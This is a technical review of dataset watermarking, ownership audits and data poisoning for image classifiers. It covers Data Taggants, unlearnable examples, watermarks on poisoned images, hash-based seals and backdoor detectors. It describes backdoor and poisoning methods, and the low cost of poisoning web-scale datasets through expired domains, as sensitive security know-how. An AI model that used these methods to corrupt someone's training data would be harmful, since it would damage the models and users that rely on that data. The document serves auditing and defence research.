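Data Taggants needs only black-box access, and the owner can calculate its false positive rate, as in the test on weights. Each key is a picture of random noise paired with a label that the owner picks at random from all the labels in the dataset. The software slightly alters some ordinary pictures so that a model trained on them learns the keys' labels, even though the owner never publishes the keys.

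It does this by matching gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example would change the model's weights. Let g be the gradient that a key picture with its secret label would produce, and let g<sub>j</sub>(δ<sub>j</sub>) be the gradient for published picture j after a small change δ<sub>j</sub>. The software chooses the changes to maximise

$$\cos\left(g,\ \sum_j g_j(\delta_j)\right)$$

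Training on the altered pictures then moves the weights in roughly the direction that training on the key would. The published pictures keep their correct labels, which match the label of the key they support. The owner calculates the gradients with their own model, since the developer's model doesn't exist yet.

To audit a suspect, the owner submits the noise pictures and counts how many of the secret labels appear among the model's k most likely answers. With K keys and C possible labels, the chance that an innocent model matches at least m keys is

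$$P(M\ge m)=\sum_{j=m}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\left(\frac{k}{C}\right)^j\left(1-\frac{k}{C}\right)^{K-j}$$

The formula holds even if an innocent model is heavily biased and, for example, labels every noise picture a carpet, because the secret labels are random and unrelated to the model. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) uses the same argument for watermarks in models themselves.

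ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so each key has a 1% chance of matching one of the ten most likely answers. With ten keys, the chance of at least two matches is 0.4%, and the chance of at least eight is about 4 in a million billion.

The formula assumes that the keys' labels are random, but Bouaziz and colleagues generated 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to teach their own model. Those ten may include labels that any model tends to give to noise, so their labels may not be random. A safe correction is to calculate as if the owner had tested all 20 keys, because the ten they kept cannot produce more matches than all 20. This raises the chance of two or more matches from 0.4% to 1.7%, but the chance of eight or more remains tiny.

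### How well Data Taggants works

Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,300 pictures, and trained four vision transformers on the altered dataset. On average, each model matched 87.5% of its ten keys. Accuracy was 64.2%, the same as without the altered pictures. When only 0.01% of the pictures were altered, 5% of the keys matched, and the result was no longer significant.

The reported combined p-value for the four models, about 10<sup>−60</sup>, overstates the evidence. Fisher's method requires independent tests, but all four tests used the same keys. Innocent models may label noise in similar ways, so a key that matches one by chance may match the others too. The p-value for a single model is more relevant to an audit, and it was already extremely small.

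Detection was less reliable when the developer trained differently from the owner. With different data augmentation, the share of matching keys fell from 87.5% to about a third, which is still strong evidence. When the architecture also differed, results varied widely. Keys made with one size of transformer usually worked on medium-sized transformers, matching 48% to 60% of the time. Keys made with a ResNet and tested on transformers matched only about one time in ten. One match out of ten has a p-value of nearly 0.1, so an owner who guessed the wrong type of model would probably learn nothing.

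Noise pictures made better keys than real photographs. With the same share of altered pictures, keys taken from ImageNet's test photographs matched only 27.5% of the time. The alterations were easier to see than those in radioactive data, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 decibels compared with 42 for radioactive data (higher values mean less distortion). Other researchers have since adapted the approach to sound in *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) and to the training text of language models in *Winter Soldier* (2025).

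### Comparing two versions of the same picture

Another method uses random choices as the key. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) use two slightly different versions of each picture. According to *RepoMark* (2025), which presents a similar method for computer code, the owner publishes one version at random, keeps the other, and later checks on which version the suspect model has a lower error.

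A model that wasn't trained on the published pictures should favour the published version about half the time. If a model favoured it for 560 of 1,000 pictures, the p-value would be below 1 in 10,000. The test doesn't depend on how accurate the model is, because both versions go through the same model.

If the owner keeps querying until the result looks convincing, each extra look at an ordinary p-value adds another chance of a false alarm. Huang and colleagues therefore use a sequential test in *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, which lets the owner stop at any time while keeping the false positive rate below its limit.

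Zhu, Han and Yang's *HoneyImage* (2025) also looks for unusually low errors, but compares the suspect model with the owner's own. The method chooses pictures that are hard to classify and alters them to widen the gap in error between models trained on them and models that were not. The labels stay the same, and the altered pictures make up 1% of the data. The paper reports strong results on skin photographs, organ scans, satellite images and CIFAR-10. But a suspect model could have a lower error because it is better than the owner's. The threshold therefore needs testing on models of different quality that did not train on the pictures, and the method offers no bound like Huang and colleagues'.

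### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods in the settings where their developers tested them.

| Method | Access needed | Share of data marked | Harm to the model | Control of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Weights | 1% | Accuracy changes by about 0.1 points | Calculated from random directions |
| Targeted backdoor | Probabilities, or labels with weaker evidence | 10% | Up to 1.4 points of accuracy, and a trigger that controls the answer | Depends on a chosen margin |
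| Untargeted backdoor | Probabilities | 10% | 1.9 to 7.7 points of accuracy, and a trigger that causes errors | Depends on a chosen margin |
| X-Mark | Probabilities | 10%; 1% also worked | No loss of accuracy, but a trigger that hides disease | Depends on a margin that an innocent model slightly exceeded |
| Data Taggants | Ten most likely labels | 0.1% | No measurable loss of accuracy | Calculated from random labels |

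For a black-box audit of a large labelled collection, Data Taggants is the best overall choice if the owner can guess roughly what kind of model the developer will train. Radioactive data is more reliable across architectures and harder to see, but detecting it requires examining the model's weights, for which an outsider would usually need a court order or the developer's cooperation. Backdoors give the strongest reactions, but an owner should use one only after testing the trigger on many models that were not trained on the marked data, and backdoors are hard to justify in medical data.

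All the methods in the table depend on labels. An owner who publishes a labelled dataset controls those labels, but a photographer whose pictures a developer scrapes and labels does not. Some models have no labels. Encoders trained by contrastive learning, for example, return only a list of features, so *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) measures differences in similarity between features instead.

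Owners of small collections also face the dilution that weakens watermarks in image generators. Bouaziz and colleagues have not tested what happens when a developer adds a marked collection to a larger one, or combines several collections that each contain a different owner's keys.

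## Can a key reveal poisoned samples that their maker has marked?

Some owners poison their own images to plant a backdoor watermark or to make the images unlearnable for anyone without permission. Artists use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to protect their work from image generators. But people with permission may train on the poisoned images without knowing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that owners add an invisible watermark to the images they poison and give permitted users the key, so that those users can find the images before training.

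### Why an owner would mark poisoned images

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post photographs that look normal but teach a classifier nothing useful. Their software adds a small change δ to each picture x with label y while it trains a stand-in model with weights θ:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

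Here L is the training error, and no pixel value may change by more than 8/255, or eight levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Both steps reduce the same error, so the noise makes the labels very easy to predict. A model trained on these pictures relies on the noise and learns little about their contents. Huang, Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When they trained the same network on unlearnable copies, its accuracy was only 20%.

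A permitted user could easily miss the problem, because developers usually test a model on pictures held back from the same collection, and these contain the same kind of noise. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023), a model trained on such a collection scored 99.99% on held-back pictures and 10% on clean ones, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a company that publishes some of its dashcam pictures for research. The company makes every picture unlearnable and adds their watermark to it. A research lab registers, accepts a licence and receives the secret key, along with software that checks for the watermark and then removes the poison by adding the opposite noise. Anyone else can download the same files but cannot train a good model on them.

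The watermark key identifies the poisoned pictures but doesn't contain the noise needed to restore them. Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, point out that users cannot recover the originals if each picture has its own noise. In the simpler version of their method, the owner multiplies each pixel value by a number close to 1 and adds a small offset, using the same numbers for every picture in a class, so a user with their key can undo the poison. If the multiplier is 1.01 and the offset is 0.005, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.51, and the user subtracts 0.005 and divides by 1.01 to get 0.5 back.

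If every picture is poisoned, the company could simply say so in the licence. The watermark becomes useful when pictures are separated from their original collection, for example when the lab merges several collections and loses track of where each file came from. Tests that need no key are less helpful here because they give one result for a whole collection. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, could fit only 47% of the labels in clean CIFAR-10 but nearly all of them in an unlearnable copy. Their 2023 tests worked when at least 60% of the pictures were poisoned, but couldn't identify which ones.

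Unlearnable pictures are also less harmful than the first results suggested. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained a ResNet-18 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% after training on Huang, Ma and colleagues' kind of poison and 84% after training on clean pictures. *SoK* (2026) reports that this poison also works less well on ImageNet than on smaller datasets.

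Mixing in clean pictures weakens the effect too. In an example from *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy, and adding the other half in unlearnable form raised this to 92.5%. The users most at risk are therefore those who train a model from scratch on mostly poisoned pictures.

### Two ways to add the mark

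Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to prepare pictures for their detector, which flags a picture if its inner product with the key is above a threshold.

In the first, marking after poisoning, the owner or a third party adds the mark to finished poisoned pictures. The key gives every pixel value a random sign, and the marking software shifts q of the values by a fixed amount ε, up or down according to their signs. The mark and the poison may change the same values, so their limits add up. If each can change a value by up to 16/255, together they can change it by up to 32/255.

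In the second approach, marking while poisoning, the owner sets aside q values for the mark and calculates the poison on the rest. The key is zero outside the marked values. No value changes by more than the larger of the two limits, but the poison can change fewer values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so a mark on 2,000 of them leaves 1,072 for the poison.

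### How long must the mark be?

The guarantee rests on the fact that random signs mostly cancel. Take one picture with d pixel values between 0 and 1, and subtract 0.5 from each. If the key's signs are random, the score of an unmarked picture is a sum of d terms that are as likely to be positive as negative. A high score requires many terms to have the same sign by luck. McDiarmid's inequality limits the chance of a score of at least a:

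$$P(\text{score}\ge a)\le e^{-2a^2/d}$$

To keep this chance below ω, the owner can set

$$a=\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\omega}}$$

The mark adds qε to the score. Poison calculated without the key has no tendency to raise or lower the score. A marked picture therefore scores below qε − a with probability at most ω. The two ranges don't overlap if qε is greater than 2a, which gives the required length for marking after poisoning:

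$$q>\frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2d\ln\tfrac{1}{\omega}}$$

For marking while poisoning, only q terms in the sum are not zero, so q replaces d in the formula for a. The condition becomes

$$q>\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\omega}$$

This length doesn't depend on the picture's size. The advantage comes from setting the key to zero outside the marked values, not from keeping the mark and the poison apart. A third party who marks samples after poisoning could therefore also use the shorter length by setting the key the same way.

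Zhu and colleagues' proof leaves out the subtraction of 0.5. Without it, the limit on the score can fail, because reversing one sign can change the total by 2 instead of 1. With ω at 5%, an all-white picture would have about an 11% chance of scoring above *a*. Fixing the error is easy and doesn't change the required lengths. For any one key, the subtraction changes every picture's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But a user who applies a fixed threshold should subtract 0.5 first.

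With ω at 5% and a change of 16/255, a CIFAR-10 image needs about 2,160 marked values if it is marked after poisoning and about 1,520 if it is marked during poisoning. Each of the two scores can fall on the wrong side of its limit up to 5% of the time, so a marked image should outscore an unmarked one at least 90% of the time.

These lengths assume that every picture has its own key. For a collection of 50,000 pictures, users would need 50,000 keys and a record of which key belongs to which file. Zhu and colleagues therefore also consider a single key for the whole collection. They require a clear gap between marked and unmarked scores, but allow the key to fail on a small share of the pictures. The conditions become

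$$q>\frac{2}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2d\ln\tfrac{1}{\omega}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad q>\frac{9}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\omega}$$

for marking after poisoning and while poisoning. The table gives the lengths at ω = 5%, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Picture size | Largest change | Values in picture | After poisoning, one key per picture | While poisoning, one key per picture | After poisoning, one key for all | While poisoning, one key for all |
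|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 16/255 | 3,072 | 2,160 | 1,520 | 4,320 | 3,420 |
| 32 × 32 | 8/255 | 3,072 | 4,320 | 6,090 | 8,650 | 13,700 |
| 224 × 224 | 16/255 | 150,528 | 15,140 | 1,520 | 30,270 | 3,420 |
| 224 × 224 | 8/255 | 150,528 | 30,270 | 6,090 | 60,540 | 13,700 |

With one key for all pictures, both required lengths exceed the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the guarantee does not apply at this size. At 8/255, the usual limit for unlearnable pictures, it does not apply even with a separate key for each picture. It becomes useful for larger pictures. At 224 by 224 pixels and 16/255, a single key needs a mark on 20% of the values if the mark is added after poisoning, or 2.3% if it is added during poisoning.

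Another weakness of the proof for a single key is that it treats the detector's failures on different pictures as independent. The proof relies on this to conclude that the share of failures in a large collection is almost certain to be small. But because all the pictures share one key, similar pictures will tend to fail together. If every picture were identical, the key would work on all of them or none. Owners can deal with this by testing a key on their own collection and drawing another if it does badly.

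Zhu and colleagues also extend the single-key result to pictures outside the collection, but the extension requires far more pictures than there are values in each picture. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the extra error term alone is above 100%, so the extension provides no guarantee.

### Does the poison still work?

The mark must also leave the poison effective. Zhu and colleagues prove that marking after poisoning does little harm to the poison when the pictures and the collection are both large. Marking while poisoning takes pixel values away from the poison, so its length has an upper limit, proportional to

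$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon_p}$$

where ε<sub>p</sub> is the largest change the poison makes. The proof doesn't give the constant of proportionality. If it were 1, the limit for CIFAR-10 would be about 880 marked values at 16/255, well below the 3,420 needed for detection with one key. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels it would be about 6,180, which leaves room for a mark that is both detectable and harmless to the poison.

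The experiments used two backdoors and two availability attacks, all of which leave the labels correct:

- Narcissus is a backdoor whose maker needs only examples from the target class. According to *Narcissus* (2022), altering 0.05% of the training data or less is enough.
- AdvSc, from *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is a backdoor that combines noise designed to fool a classifier with the kind of poison used in availability attacks.
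- UE is Huang, Ma and colleagues' method for making pictures unlearnable.
- AP is an availability attack that uses noise designed to fool a trained classifier as its poison.

Zhu and colleagues capped changes at 16/255 for the backdoors and 8/255 for the availability attacks, and used the same limits for the marks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each marked version of CIFAR-10. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the AUROC for telling marked poisoned pictures from clean ones, and the second measures the poison's strength. For the backdoors, the second number is the share of test pictures with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label, so higher means stronger poison. For UE and AP, it is accuracy on clean test pictures, so lower means stronger poison.

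Marking after poisoning gave these results:

| Marked values | Narcissus | AdvSc | UE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 95% | – / 96% | – / 11% | – / 9% |
| 100 | 0.552 / 93% | 0.804 / 98% | 0.584 / 10% | 0.569 / 10% |
| 500 | 0.951 / 93% | 0.922 / 97% | 0.781 / 12% | 0.862 / 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 / 92% | 0.981 / 94% | 0.950 / 11% | 0.974 / 11% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 / 90% | 0.999 / 80% | 0.999 / 9% | 0.999 / 10% |
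| 3,000 | 1.000 / 90% | 1.000 / 75% | 1.000 / 10% | 1.000 / 14% |

Marking while poisoning gave these:

| Marked values | Narcissus | AdvSc | UE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.929 / 91% | 0.968 / 97% | 0.820 / 10% | 0.695 / 10% |
| 500 | 0.997 / 95% | 0.999 / 96% | 0.993 / 10% | 0.893 / 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 / 92% | 1.000 / 84% | 0.999 / 9% | 0.995 / 22% |
| 1,500 | 1.000 / 81% | 1.000 / 56% | 1.000 / 10% | 1.000 / 32% |
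| 2,000 | 1.000 / 22% | 1.000 / 30% | 1.000 / 10% | 1.000 / 39% |
| 2,500 | 1.000 / 12% | 1.000 / 12% | 1.000 / 89% | 1.000 / 37% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 10% | 1.000 / 10% | 1.000 / 92% | 1.000 / 93% |

Marking after poisoning needed 1,000 to 2,000 values for reliable detection, but three of the four attacks stayed close to full strength even with 3,000. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the fourth, AdvSc, weakens more because its poison relies on the top-left quarter of the picture.

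Marking while poisoning achieved good detection with shorter marks, but long marks removed most of the poison's effect. The success of the Narcissus backdoor fell from 95% to 22% with 2,000 marked values, whereas 500 values gave an AUROC of 0.997 without weakening the backdoor. UE kept its full effect up to 2,000 marked values but lost nearly all of it by 2,500. For AP, no length gave near-perfect detection without weakening the poison, so marking after poisoning is the better option.

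The marks worked far better than the theory guarantees, since it guarantees nothing for a single key in any row of either table. McDiarmid's inequality has to hold for even the worst possible picture, and real pictures are easier. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown which lengths are sufficient but not which are necessary. The evidence for small pictures is therefore experimental, despite the word "provable" in the paper's title.

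The results did fit the theory's prediction of how the required mark length depends on picture size. TinyImageNet pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, so the length required for marking after poisoning should double. For UE, 1,000 marked values gave an AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10, and 2,000 gave 0.960 on TinyImageNet. For AP, the figures were 0.974 and 0.964. When Zhu and colleagues marked while poisoning with UE, the required length should not depend on picture size, and a mark of 1,000 values gave an AUROC above 0.99 on both collections.

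Strengthening the mark also helps detection and weakens the poison. With 1,000 values marked during AdvSc poisoning, raising the mark's limit from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the AUROC from 0.866 to 1.000 but cut the backdoor's success from 92% to 36%. For Narcissus at 4/255, marking after poisoning gave a higher AUROC than marking during poisoning (0.911 versus 0.830), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

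The paper gives no error bars, so such reversals may be due to chance. Its tests on other networks give a rough idea of how much the results vary. With 1,000 values marked after poisoning, the AUROC for UE ranged from 0.947 to 0.973 across seven kinds of network. The detector never uses the trained network, so these differences probably come from changes in the poison or the key between runs. Small gaps in the tables are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

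Adding and checking the mark takes little time. On one graphics processor, creating the UE poison for CIFAR-10 took about 80 minutes, and marking afterwards took another 30 seconds. Calculating the mark and poison together took about 90 minutes. Detection took about 40 seconds.

The inner product works only if each pixel is still in its original place, so flipping or cropping a picture can make it fail. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the key to make marked copies of clean pictures and train a neural network to recognise them after such changes. When 500 values were marked during poisoning, this network had an AUROC of at least 0.99 after flips, colour changes and the removal of random patches. Its AUROC was still between 0.94 and 1.00 after two kinds of neural network had rebuilt the pictures.

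### Clean pictures with the same mark

Zhu and colleagues also marked CIFAR-10 pictures that contained no poison. The table shows the AUROC for telling them from unmarked pictures, followed by the accuracy of a model trained on the marked pictures. A model trained on unmarked pictures had an accuracy of 95.3%.

| Marked values | Changes up to 8/255 | Changes up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.832 / 94.5% | 0.968 / 93.7% |
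| 1,000 | 0.970 / 94.1% | 0.993 / 92.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.995 / 93.4% | 1.000 / 90.3% |
| 2,500 | 1.000 / 93.5% | 1.000 / 88.7% |

The AUROC reaches 1.000 here too, so the detector must be finding the mark and not the poison. The arithmetic supports this. In marking while poisoning, the key is zero at every pixel value that the poison can change, so the poison adds nothing to the score. In marking after poisoning, a mark on 2,000 values at 16/255 adds about 125 to the score, while poison of the same strength across the whole picture adds a random amount with a standard deviation of at most 3.5.

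*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) lists Zhu and colleagues' watermark among methods for detecting unlearnable examples. This classification is accurate only for pictures whose makers marked them. The detector also cannot determine whether the poison still works, so a picture will still test positive if a permitted user removes the poison but leaves the mark in place.

The mark itself reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 4.9 percentage points when it covered 2,000 values at 16/255, although Zhu and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. Users should therefore remove the mark along with the poison. With a single key, they can easily subtract the pattern if the owner also tells them which values were marked and by how much.

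A positive result means "poisoned" only if the owner marks every poisoned picture and no others with that key. This matters most for backdoors, which may need very few poisoned pictures. At a rate of 0.05%, Narcissus would alter 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. If the owner marked only those 25, a user could remove them and keep almost everything else, although a false positive rate of one in a thousand would also flag about 50 clean pictures. A user who removed every flagged picture would have nothing left to train on if the owner had marked the whole collection. An owner who also wants to mark clean pictures, for example for a data-use audit, should use a separate key for them.

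## Can a watermark expose poison that an enemy has planted?

An enemy has no reason to mark poisoned images with the defender's key, so a detector that looks for that mark will not find them. A defender can still prepare by marking or sealing trusted images and later checking the marks or seals for damage. Robust watermarks are a poor choice for this because they survive the poisoning. Hashes and similar seals catch every change to a file, but most changes are harmless, and a seal cannot reveal poison that was in the data before the owner sealed it.

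### Why a robust watermark survives poisoning

Suppose a defender adds a robust watermark to every trusted image, then trusts any image that passes the detector. In the earlier example of a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, shifting 40,000 pixel values by 0.02 added 800 to the score. If the detector first subtracts 0.5 from every value, unmarked images score around 0, with a standard deviation of at most 100, so a threshold of 400 separates marked images from unmarked ones well.

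An attacker now changes every pixel value by 8/255, or about 0.031, the usual limit for unlearnable examples. These changes are more than one and a half times as large as the mark. But the attacker doesn't know the signs in the key, so a change is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and the total effect has a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{40{,}000}\approx 6.3$$

Even a drop of four standard deviations would lower a score of about 800 by only 25, so the poisoned copy would still pass as genuine. An attacker with the key could move every value against its sign and lower the score by 1,255.

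Many backdoor triggers affect the score even less. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels covers 27 colour values, each of which can change by at most 1, so the score can change by at most 27. Some poisoners change only the picture's label, which has no effect on an image watermark.

The defender could compare exact scores instead of using a threshold, but would need a record of each image's original score. A defender who keeps such records could store a hash of each image instead, which is far more sensitive to changes.

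Robustness helps an owner recognise an edited copy, but it makes the same watermark a poor test for tampering.

### Seals that break when a file changes

To add a simple fragile watermark to an image, software divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For each block, it computes a checksum from a secret key, the block's position and everything except the lowest bit of each colour value. It then writes the checksum into those lowest bits, which changes each value by at most one level out of 255.

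A detector with the key recomputes each checksum and compares it with the stored bits. A colour block of this size can hold 192 bits, so an attacker without the key has practically no chance of altering it unnoticed. The detector also shows which block changed. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that also covers images, describes designs that locate changes to within a pair of pixels. Other designs add a second watermark for restoring the damaged area.

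A hash does the same job without altering the picture. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same string. The owner publishes the hashes, and users recompute them before training. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack that damages image classifiers through their training data, recommends this defence. It warns against weaker functions such as MD5, because an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's.

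Anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both a picture and its published hash will escape notice. An authentication tag prevents this by adding a secret key k. With HMAC, a standard method built from a hash function, the tag for picture x<sub>i</sub> with identifier id<sub>i</sub> is

$$t_i=\mathrm{HMAC}_k(\mathrm{id}_i,\,x_i)$$

An attacker cannot compute a valid tag for an altered picture without the secret key k. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding such tags to their watermark, with one key for the watermark and another for the tags. Someone who obtained only the watermark key could then mark new pictures but could not produce valid tags for them.

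They haven't tested this scheme, and it has two gaps. First, the same key creates and checks the tags, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. They propose preventing this by keeping the key inside protected hardware. A digital signature would also work, because the owner signs with a private key and users check with a public one. Second, the tag doesn't cover the label, so a relabelled picture would still pass. Including the label in the sealed data would fix this.

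*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) does this for sound recordings. Its software hashes each sample's identifier, label and files together, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing a single label changes the root, so signing the root protects the whole dataset. Checking one sample against the root takes about log<sub>2</sub> N steps for N samples, or 21 for the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet.

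Speed need not be a serious obstacle either. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) attaches a hash to each data point and checks it on the GPU as the data loads, up to 180 times faster than a CPU baseline.

However, a valid seal proves only that the data hasn't changed since somebody sealed it. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the provider's signing process is secure, but if the provider signs a poisoned picture, the signature will still be valid. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that standard procedures don't cover insiders or people who use false credentials. It also describes an attack in which someone edits a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot is taken, leaving the community no time to review the change. A hash computed from that snapshot would certify the poisoned version.

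### Hashing a real image collection

No published experiment appears to have tested fragile watermarks as seals for training images. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) reviews nearly 20 works, which use them to protect trained models instead. The closest test of hashes is in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which studies datasets of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

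The researchers estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. They simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 pictures in a dataset of about 400 million and training a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

They also had the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available.

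Most of these mismatches were probably harmless, because websites routinely re-encode, crop or resize images, and any of these changes a file's hash. The researchers searched for domains where both the pictures and the owner had changed, and found no evidence of poisoning. One domain belonged to a speculator who served advertisements, and two others had re-encoded their images but had not actually changed owners. The search covered only domains with more than ten images, so it could have missed a small attack.

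A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, so it would reject fewer harmless pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same hash as the original. Gao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with semi-fragile watermarks for models, which should withstand ordinary pruning (the removal of unimportant weights) but react to a backdoor. Developers struggle to choose settings that separate the two. The problem is at least as hard for images, because poison can change pixel values less than heavy JPEG compression does.

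Hashes work much better when everyone downloads the same files from one place and checks them before any resizing or recompression. The maintainer also needs to compute them early. COYO-700M, which has 747 million images, took nearly a year to assemble. On the day of its release, about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. If the maintainer had computed hashes from a fresh download that day, they could have recorded an attacker's replacements as the correct images.

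Only two of the 13 datasets the researchers examined offered cryptographic hashes of their images, and most download scripts for those two did not check the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and a popular download tool gained an option to check them.

### Is an image without a watermark suspicious?

A defender could also treat a missing watermark as a warning, which can work in a closed collection. Suppose a company marks a million pictures as it takes them, and an attacker adds 1,000 unmarked poisoned ones. If processing destroys the mark in 1% of the genuine pictures, the rule flags about 10,000 of them along with the 1,000 poisoned ones, so about one flag in eleven is right. If only 0.01% of the genuine pictures lose their marks, ten flags in eleven are right. The rule still misses marked pictures that the attacker has altered.

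On the open web, most images carry no watermark, and the rest carry marks from many companies that use different keys. Suppose, generously, that a developer can detect a mark in 5% of a crawl, and that 0.01% of the crawl is poisoned and unmarked. Rejecting every unmarked image would discard 95% of the crawl. Poison would make up 0.0105% of the rejected images, compared with 0.01% of the whole crawl, so a missing mark would be almost worthless as evidence of poisoning. The developer can't use hashes here either, because there is no trusted original version of the web to compare against.

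A watermark can also disappear because someone has cleaned the picture, which can make it safer to train on. Zhu and colleagues applied diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to remove small disturbances, to watermarked, poisoned pictures. The AUROC for detecting the watermark fell to between 0.52 and 0.54, close to guessing, but the poison largely stopped working too. Models trained on purified unlearnable pictures reached about 85% accuracy, compared with about 10% before purification, and the two backdoors succeeded at most 17% of the time.

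### Dataset watermarks that look like poison

A search for an enemy's poison may instead find a watermark that the dataset's owner planted. Backdoor watermarks, which let an owner test a classifier with a secret trigger, are a form of poison. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* uses four published backdoor attacks as watermarks. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that anomaly detection may find such watermarks, especially when the owner has also changed the labels.

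Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, tested whether a developer accused of using a protected dataset could find its marked images. They put six backdoor watermarks into CIFAR-10 and ran a detector that looks for unusual high-frequency patterns. The detector was 99.1% to 100% accurate for five of the watermarks, including one designed to be invisible, and 90.2% accurate for BadNets, a simple patch of pixels.

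The BadNets figure may mean very little. The researchers marked 10% of the images and don't report a separate false positive rate. If they measured accuracy over the whole dataset, a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 90%. The other five results are strong however accuracy was measured. A developer could use such a detector to remove an owner's watermark before training, without knowing the key or even suspecting that the altered images were a watermark.

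### Finding poison without a key

Detectors made for finding poison don't need the defender to mark anything in advance. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a recent example, Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR). It does need some images the defender knows are clean, normally 30 per class.

The defender first trains a classifier on the suspicious dataset and extracts a list of features h from each image. SCR then tries to rebuild those features as a weighted average of the features h<sub>j</sub> of clean images with the same label:

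$$r=h-\sum_j a_j h_j,\qquad a_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j a_j=1$$

The software chooses the weights a<sub>j</sub> separately for each image, to make the remainder r small. A large remainder is not enough to condemn an image, because an unusual but harmless picture also leaves one. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images in a class share, since images with the same trigger should differ from clean ones in a similar way. If the shift in one class is far larger than in the others, SCR scores that class's images by the inner product

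$$s=\frac{u\cdot r}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

where u is the estimated shift. It flags images whose scores are too high compared with those of the clean references. This is nearly the same arithmetic as in a watermark detector, but SCR estimates the direction from the suspicious images instead of reading it from a secret key.

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors on up to twelve backdoor attacks. The table gives the average share of poisoned images caught, then the false positive rate. The last column shows whichever other detector caught the most.

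| Dataset | SCR | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% / 2.0% | SPECTRE: 86.0% / 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% / 0.4% | SAM-Beatrix: 68.8% / 5.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% / 0.2% | Confusion Training: 87.0% / 1.2% |

SPECTRE had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned images. SCR flagged nothing on datasets without poison.

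With BadNets poison in 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, SCR caught 491 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 505 clean ones. These false flags do little harm if the developer only wants to clean the data. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the model, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a model trained on clean data. The flags are much less useful as evidence that a particular image is poisoned, because about half of them were wrong.

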